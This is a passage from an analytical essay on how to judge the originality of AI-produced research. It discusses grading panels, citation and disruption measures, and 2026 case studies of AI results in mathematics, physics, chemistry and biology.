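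Models can also agree with each other and still judge originality badly. *APRES* (2026) reports that committees of language models can be much more consistent than the NeurIPS committees, especially if the models come from the same family. But related models have similar training and may share the same biases. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers according to the number of references would agree perfectly and still be wrong. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* cites evidence that model-written reviews concentrate on technical validity and give less attention to novelty than experts do. A judge with this bias would be least reliable at the top of a scale, where grades depend most on originality.

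The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study also had model reviewers, including one that read only the finished paper. Over many rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended acceptance and identified many of the faults that the human graders later found. That is encouraging, but both papers were bad, and a judge that rejects everything would have reached the same verdicts. To validate a judge of originality, examiners need unpublished work, some that experts consider excellent and some that they consider poor.

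### Waiting for the citations

Another approach is to see how often other researchers later cite the work. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up citations for its papers. Among the 414 accepted papers they traced, the correlation between review scores and citations was 0.05, which was not significant. Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. The difference may be partly because the accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and a narrow range makes any correlation harder to detect.

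Citation counts measure use rather than originality, since a convenient dataset may collect thousands. The disruption index tries to measure whether a paper replaced earlier work or added to it. It sorts later papers into three groups:

- F papers cite the paper in question but none of its references.
- B papers cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- R papers cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

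The index is

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

D runs from −1 to 1. It is based on the idea that after a real change of direction, researchers cite the new paper and stop citing the work that came before it. If F is 10, B is 5 and R is 5, then D = (10 − 5) / 20 = 0.25.

The main criticism is that the index depends heavily on citation habits and on the quality of the database. If the database lost the reference list of the paper in this example, all 15 papers that cite it would count as F, no papers would count as B or R, and D would jump to 1, the highest possible score. Longer reference lists can also lower the index, because authors then cite the older work too, even if the new paper influenced them just as much. A company could also raise the index on purpose. If 20 agent-written papers cited only this paper, D would rise from 0.25 to 0.625.

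Even a perfect citation measure would arrive too late for most uses of a grading scheme. A laboratory deciding whether to release a model can't wait seven years for citations to accumulate, and the model will be obsolete by then. Delayed measures are more useful for checking judges, because examiners can compare the judges' early grades with what later happened to the work.

### How much agreement is enough?

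A sceptic can conclude from this that nobody can measure the top tier. Franceschelli and Musolesi call testing for transformational creativity "an open, and potentially unsolvable, problem". One existing kind of test trains a model on examples with a certain number of dimensions and asks it to extend them by one more. To build such a test for a real science, the examiner would already have to know the missing dimension, and finding it is the achievement the test is supposed to detect.

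Defenders of tiers answer that a scheme doesn't need fine distinctions and can use a few broad levels, like Google DeepMind's for the significance of mathematical results, and a blind panel of experts. The NeurIPS results give this some support. When Beygelzimer and colleagues stopped counting disagreements that the committees had marked as borderline, disagreement fell from 23% to 16%.

Broad levels help much less if the top one is rare. Suppose two panels each grade 1,000 results and put 50 in the top tier. I would want the second panel to confirm at least four out of five of the first panel's choices, because otherwise the label depends too much on which panel assigned it. At that threshold, the panels would share 40 top-tier results and disagree on 20, for an overall agreement of 98%. Panels choosing at random would agree on 90.5%. The corresponding κ is about 0.79, more than twice the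 value for acceptance at NeurIPS.

Larger panels would get closer to this. In 2021 the average scores of the two committees had a correlation of 0.586. If m committees like these pool their scores and their errors are independent, the correlation r between two such panels rises to

mr / (1 + (m − 1)r)

The table shows how often a second panel would confirm the first, assuming that scores follow a bell curve and that each panel has four reviewers, the usual number Huang found for that year.

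| Committees in each panel | Reviewers | Correlation between panels | Confirmed in the top half | Confirmed in the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.59 | 70% | 30% |
| 3 | 12 | 0.81 | 80% | 50% |
| 7 | 28 | 0.91 | 86% | 65% |
| 23 | 92 | 0.97 | 92% | 80% |

Twelve reviewers would be enough to separate the top half of the field from the bottom half, but identifying the top 5% would take about 92. The real committees agreed even less than the model predicts, since each confirmed only about 11% of the other's choices for talks and special mention.

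Defenders of the top tier can fairly object to the bell curve, because major discoveries may stand out from other good work far more than the best conference papers do. If so, a small panel would recognize them. This is most plausible for famous open problems, which specialists agreed were important long before anyone solved them, and least plausible for new concepts, where the panel has no earlier agreement to rely on.

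The reply seems right about separating competent research from poor research, but seems unproven for original insight. To test it, organizers could give two blind panels several hundred unpublished results from people and AI systems, including enough strong ones to fill the top tier. Both panels would grade the results, then grade them again after other researchers had tried to use them. I would accept the tier if at least 80% of the results that one panel placed at the top were also placed there by the other panel and stayed there in the second grading. The experiment would be expensive, and experts are already short of time. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists in which 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

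## Does success in mathematics carry over to experimental science?

A computer can check a finished proof in hours. A chemist has to run a reaction to know whether it works, and doctors may need years of trials to learn whether a drug helps patients. If discovery is search plus checking, AI systems should advance fastest in fields where results are easy to check, and should speed up in other fields as checks there improve. But if original insight is a separate ability, success in proofs is weak evidence that AI systems will produce new theories, however easy checking becomes.

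Both views are consistent with AI systems advancing first in mathematics, so that early progress doesn't show which view is right. Fields where results take longer to check provide more useful evidence.

### A fluid that breaks down

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density with velocity u, pressure p, viscosity ν and an outside force f, the main equation is

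∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

For about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a singularity, a point where the speed becomes infinite in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a singularity can form, and a version of the proof in Lean. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, about 10,000 agents working at once reached the solution after 88 hours, and writing and checking the Lean version took another 17 hours. The solution is a vortex that spirals in towards a point and speeds up as it shrinks.

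Anyone can write down a flow that breaks down and use the equation to calculate the force that would produce it. That force usually becomes infinite too, which the rules forbid. The hard part is finding a flow for which the equation's other terms grow without limit but cancel, so that the force stays smooth.

A rough estimate shows why this is possible. In a vortex of width L and speed U, the term (u·∇)u is about U²/L and the viscous term is about νU/L². They are equal when U is about ν/L. If the width then halves, the speed doubles and both terms grow eightfold, so they can stay in balance. The energy, which is proportional to U²L³, halves. This estimate shows only that the terms can remain similar in size, while the proof has to make them cancel.

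The outside force also limits the result. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Proving A or B would show that a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth. Proving C or D would show that a flow can break down, possibly under a smooth outside force. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D. Mathematicians still don't know whether a fluid with no outside force can break down.

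Lean makes a mistake in the reasoning very unlikely, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the Clay Institute's. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the Navier–Stokes problem as solved on the day of the announcement, while Mint wrote that independent mathematicians still had to examine the proof. By late November, even Oppenheim's *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026), which sharply criticized another AI-assisted result, listed Navier–Stokes among the problems that AI had proved.

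The origin of the idea is less settled than the proof. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data, used their ideas and then spent about $15 million on computing to finish the proof. OpenAI denies this, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). Checking the proofs can't settle the dispute, and grading the agents' autonomy would require records of what they read and when.

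### Hundreds of proofs at once

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, roughly 11 for each published family. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results came from one fixed procedure, which used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result. Two exceptions were a result on the Riemann zeta function and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for one class of objects, the CM abelian varieties.

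Some of the claims are about famous problems. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can find approximate answers to hard problems, and a proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. The Riemann Hypothesis is the stronger statement that it has none with real part greater than 1/2.

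Corrections began the next day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one of them and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version.

Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says that an independent advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the breakthroughs, but International Business Times Australia says that the group has not endorsed them. The second account is more plausible, because nobody could have refereed hundreds of papers in a few days. The group had advised OpenAI on how to release the results.

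Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that people should treat as unverified any claim that a single agent solved a problem from a single prompt, until others can use the model and repeat the result. His objection is about whether the AI worked autonomously, so it would apply even if every proof were correct.

The papers can also be hard to read. Information Age describes a senior researcher who found his favourite problem among those solved and couldn't understand the solution. He said that as a journal editor he would have thrown the paper away. A proof that experts can't follow may settle a question without giving them a method to use elsewhere, and such methods usually account for much of a theorem's significance.

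Other experts have no doubt that these systems now work on questions that matter. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) described his shock, after an earlier OpenAI batch, at seeing a problem he had spent a couple of years on as a graduate student. The announcements about Erdős problems had not affected him that way, but he cared deeply about these answers.

Even in mathematics, checking is quick only for results that somebody has translated into Lean. Suppose each family has one main result, and each of the roughly 216 results without a Lean version needs two referees for 40 hours each. Checking them would take about 17,000 hours, or more than nine years of one person's work. At OpenAI's average, the computing behind all 372 families would take about 1,100 hours.

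### Calculations in physics

Theoretical physics is the science closest to mathematics, and much of the mathematical skill carries over. *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026) describes a test of 50 unpublished research problems, each of which would take a leading expert nearly a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Physicists at first marked several of Astra's answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in their own solutions.

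The problems required known methods, not new discoveries. The one that no model solved involved finding the differential equation behind a given curve. That is closer to Kepler's task of finding a law from data, but the question was ambiguous, so a single failure is weak evidence.

AI systems have contributed new results too. In early 2026, the physicist Andrew Strominger took OpenAI a problem that he and his colleagues had been unable to solve. It concerned gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. GPT-5.2 Pro proposed a formula, and an internal OpenAI model proved it after running for 12 hours. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) adds that the physicists then spent a week breaking down the solution, checking it by hand and writing the paper. Strominger had picked a problem he could state clearly, which isn't possible for most open questions in physics.

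People supplied more of the idea in Nathaniel Craig's work on lattice theory, which replaces continuous space and time with a grid of points. The method works well for the strong nuclear force, but physicists have struggled for about fifty years to apply it to the weak force. Craig proposed extending a 1998 method by Martin Lüscher, and Astra led the proof after several rounds with outside experts. *AI and Chiral Fermions* notes that Craig had apparently never written about lattice theory before. Astra gave him the skills of a mathematical collaborator in that field.

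In the project that the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz describes in *vibe physics*, Claude wrote more than 110 drafts for him. He found it fast and tireless but sloppy, and expert supervision was essential because only a specialist could judge its accuracy. Reviewers can miss such errors. In 2025 *Physics Letters B* published a paper whose main idea came from GPT-5. According to *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), the paper gave the wrong answer to a question whose correct answer physicists had known for 35 years.

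### A month in a chemistry laboratory

Chemists have to test their calculations by experiment, because the results may differ. In October 2026, Google and the company Molecule.one connected the Gemini 4 Argon model to Molecule.one's Maria platform and a robotic laboratory to look for a new reaction. They found one that removes a nitrogen atom from a molecule and joins two common building blocks with a carbon–carbon bond, which is useful in making drugs.

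| Stage | Experiments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First plan, which the system wrote in 30 minutes and chemists then adjusted | 384 | One worked |
| Second plan, with a problem ingredient replaced | 96 | 37 worked |
| Final run, with all steps in one container | 7 | 6 worked |

The first round failed because two ingredients in nearly all the experiments were incompatible. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* reports that neither the people nor the AI had noticed this beforehand, and that chemists found it afterwards. The one successful experiment happened to leave out one of the two.

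Searching in large batches is vulnerable to shared mistakes. The batch tested many pairs of starting compounds but effectively only one version of the chemistry, so one mistake ruined nearly all 384 experiments. If the experiments had been independent, each with a 5% chance of working, the chance that all of them would fail would have been about three in a billion (0.95³⁸⁴).

By 1 November the team had shown that the reaction works with a broad range of starting compounds, which is a real experimental result and a fast one. But the accounts include no comparison with chemists working without the AI, or with a simpler program choosing the experiments, so it is unclear how much time the system saved. The final success rate is also uncertain, since six out of seven is compatible with a true rate from about 42% to nearly 100%.

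It is not clear whether the AI or the researchers chose the reaction. UA.News, citing TechCrunch, writes that the AI proposed removing the nitrogen. РБК-Україна's *ШІ наближає "інопланетну науку"*, which cites Molecule.one, writes that the researchers set this task and the AI proposed a way to do it. The difference matters because King's scale of autonomy ranks choosing a question well above answering it. Both accounts mention that the AI made errors in reading the scientific literature, and РБК-Україна says that the AI sometimes invented facts.

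### Drugs, bacteria and an enzyme

Biological tests are slower still, and the two best-known systems have relied on people to run them. Google's Co-Scientist generates hypotheses, criticizes them and ranks them against each other. Biologists at Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. After years of work on the problem, they already had an unpublished answer, which was that the DNA spreads by using tails from different viruses. Co-Scientist ranked the same explanation first within days.

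The comparison slightly overstates Co-Scientist's achievement. An earlier paper by the same biologists had contained part of the answer, and the years they spent included the experiments that proved it, while Co-Scientist only had to propose it. In other tests, Co-Scientist suggested existing drugs for a blood cancer and targets for treating liver scarring. Some of these suggestions worked in cells or small lab-grown tissues, an early stage of drug research that most candidates don't get past.

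Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, completed more of the cycle. People chose the disease, dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature and proposed helping cells at the back of the eye clear away waste. People tested its first candidate drugs on cells. Robin then analysed the results and suggested a second round, which led to ripasudil, a drug that doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

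Researchers had already studied drugs of the same class for another form of the disease, so the proposal was a sensible step from existing knowledge. The evidence comes from cell cultures, so we don't yet know whether the proposed drug helps patients. The system did use an experimental result to choose the next experiment, which a prover working only with Lean never has to do.

Anthropic's main claim in this area is disputed. In September 2026, the company said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a research group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, at least part of the idea may have come from Claude's users. As with Navier–Stokes, dated records of the conversations would do more to resolve this than another test of the result.

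### Better ideas or more ideas?

These cases suggest why a system that produces ideas quickly helps less in a laboratory than in mathematics. Suppose that each idea takes g days to produce and c days to test, that a fraction p of ideas work, and that a team handles one at a time. The average time for each success is

(g + c) / p

If an idea takes 30 days to produce and 1 day to test, and one idea in ten works, each success takes 310 days on average. A system that produces ideas in 1 day cuts this to 20 days. If each test takes 300 days, the same system cuts the average only from 3,300 days to 3,010.

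Doubling the share of ideas that work halves the time in both cases, so in slow fields, picking good candidates matters much more than producing many. People who believe insight is a separate ability also think machines lack this kind of judgement. Running tests in parallel helps too, as long as the tests don't share a hidden mistake.

### Theories that nobody can test

Fundamental theories are the hardest to check. Quantum effects of gravity should become strong at energies about 10¹⁵ times higher than the largest particle collider reaches. Physicists have not been able to choose between the existing theories of quantum gravity by experiment.

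*An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, November 2026) proposes a new way to quantize gravity. Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford who also works at OpenAI, developed several of the calculations and proofs with GPT-6 Astra over many months, using about 400 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes).

Physicists usually start with a fixed spacetime and treat gravity as small ripples in it. These calculations produce infinities that nobody can remove. Chandrasekaran starts instead with a region between two events, enclosed by the light cone spreading out from the first and the one converging on the second. He solves the equations that restrict the gravitational data on these cones, then turns the remaining classical quantities into quantum ones.

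His headline result is a finite value for the creation and annihilation of a pair of gravitons, the supposed particles of gravity. Expanding in powers of the gravitational constant before adding everything up would give an infinite answer. A simple integral behaves in the same way:

∫₁^∞ dk / [k(1 + gk)] = ln((1 + g)/g)

For g = 0.01, this is about 4.6. But if you expand in powers of g first, you start with the integral of 1/k, which is infinite. The whole sum is finite, and the infinity comes from the order of the steps.

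Chandrasekaran also derives the accepted formula for a black hole's entropy, which is proportional to the area of its horizon, and a small correction to that formula. The correction's coefficient, 106/45, agrees with an earlier result by Ashoke Sen. This is a useful check, but it is better evidence that the calculation is correct than that its assumptions are, because both calculations use the same standard result about graviton fluctuations.

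He also knew the target in advance. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), published days before the preprint, distinguishes between explaining a known result and predicting a new one. General relativity explained Mercury's known orbit and predicted how much the sun would bend starlight. The preprint so far makes no prediction of a new result.

Oppenheim objects to the method. Turning classical quantities into quantum ones is ambiguous, because position times momentum is the same in either order in classical physics but not in quantum mechanics. One classical theory can therefore lead to several different quantum ones, none of which has to reduce to general relativity at large scales. He thinks the preprint avoids a few of the old problems and assumes away or ignores the rest. *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026) summarizes a critique that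 states one of these objections more precisely, which is that the preprint takes as an axiom that the physics doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, but doesn't prove that a consistent theory satisfying all its axioms exists.

Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* notes that Oppenheim supports a rival theory. It also lists limits that don't depend on his view: the preprint's theory describes space without matter, the preprint describes one step as heuristic, and nothing in the theory can be measured today.

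In Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony*, the mathematician Peter Woit dismisses the preprint as worthless and a publicity stunt. The physicist Hontas Farmer says it overlaps with many existing ideas. This has some support, since *Quantization of Gravity on Null Hypersurfaces* (July 2026) had already taken a step in this direction for small ripples. Another physicist, Nirmalya Kajuri, is more impressed by the quantity of work, which would have taken years without AI.

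Lean might catch errors in a theory like this, but it could not show whether the theory describes nature. In its other physics claim of the autumn, OpenAI announced rigorous proofs that several quantum field theories exist, including what it called a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of particles. Assessors mainly checked that the Lean version of the simplest theory matched the claims in words. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit objects that the supposed completion has no Higgs field, the part of the Standard Model that gives particles mass. If he is right, the proof could be flawless even though the theory does not describe our world.

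### Who did what

| Case | Who posed the question | Who supplied the key idea | Who or what checked it | New concept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | Mathematicians | OpenAI's system, by its account; in dispute | Lean | None reported |
| 722 manuscripts | OpenAI gave the model 4,000 problems | Mostly the model, by OpenAI's account | Lean, for about 42% of main results | None recognized yet |
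| Gluon formula | Physicists | GPT-5.2 Pro | An internal model, then physicists by hand | No |
| Lattice theory | Craig | Craig for the strategy, Astra for much of the proof | Lean in part, and outside experts | No, it extends Lüscher's method |
| Nitrogen removal | Accounts differ | Gemini and Maria, with corrections by chemists | Robotic laboratory and chemists | No, a new reaction |
| Spread of bacterial DNA | Biologists | The biologists first, then Co-Scientist | The biologists' experiments | No |
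| Eye disease | People chose the disease | Robin | People, in cell cultures | No |
| Enzyme system | Unclear | In dispute | Unclear | None reported |
| Quantum gravity | Chandrasekaran | He and Astra; the division is unclear | No independent confirmation yet | Critics see none |

Reasoning has carried over from mathematics to physics, and to some extent to chemistry and biology. The search view explains well why results become fewer and less certain as checks become slower. It explains the second column less well, since people chose the question in at least seven of the nine cases. The last column is only weak evidence for the view that insight is separate, because most of these results are less than a year old and people often recognize a new concept late.

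Companies also put far more computing power into some fields than others. Mathematics may be ahead partly because it is an inexpensive way to impress investors and customers.

### Letting the machine ask

A fairer test would let the system choose its own questions in a field where laboratory checks are already quick, such as enzyme chemistry. The system and experts would each publish their questions in advance, with a prediction for each and a reason why the answer would matter. Laboratories with no ties to the developer would then test both sets without knowing which came from the system.

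At least two laboratories should test each prediction. Suppose a system makes 1,000 predictions, of which 20 are true, and a test detects 80% of true effects but passes 5% of false ones. One round gives 16 correct positives and 49 false ones, so only about a quarter of the apparent discoveries are real. If a second laboratory independently repeats the test on those 65 positives, about 13 true effects and 2 or 3 false ones remain, and the share that are real rises to 84%.

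After perhaps five years, the organizers would count how often other groups had built on each confirmed answer. If 30% of the experts' questions and 10% of the machine's led to further work, about 62 confirmed answers from each source would usually be enough to detect the difference. A gap of that size between equally well confirmed answers would support the view that choosing a fruitful question is a separate ability. If the machine's questions did as well as the experts', that view would lose its best remaining evidence, and a shortage of tests would seem to be the main reason for the slow pace of laboratory discovery.
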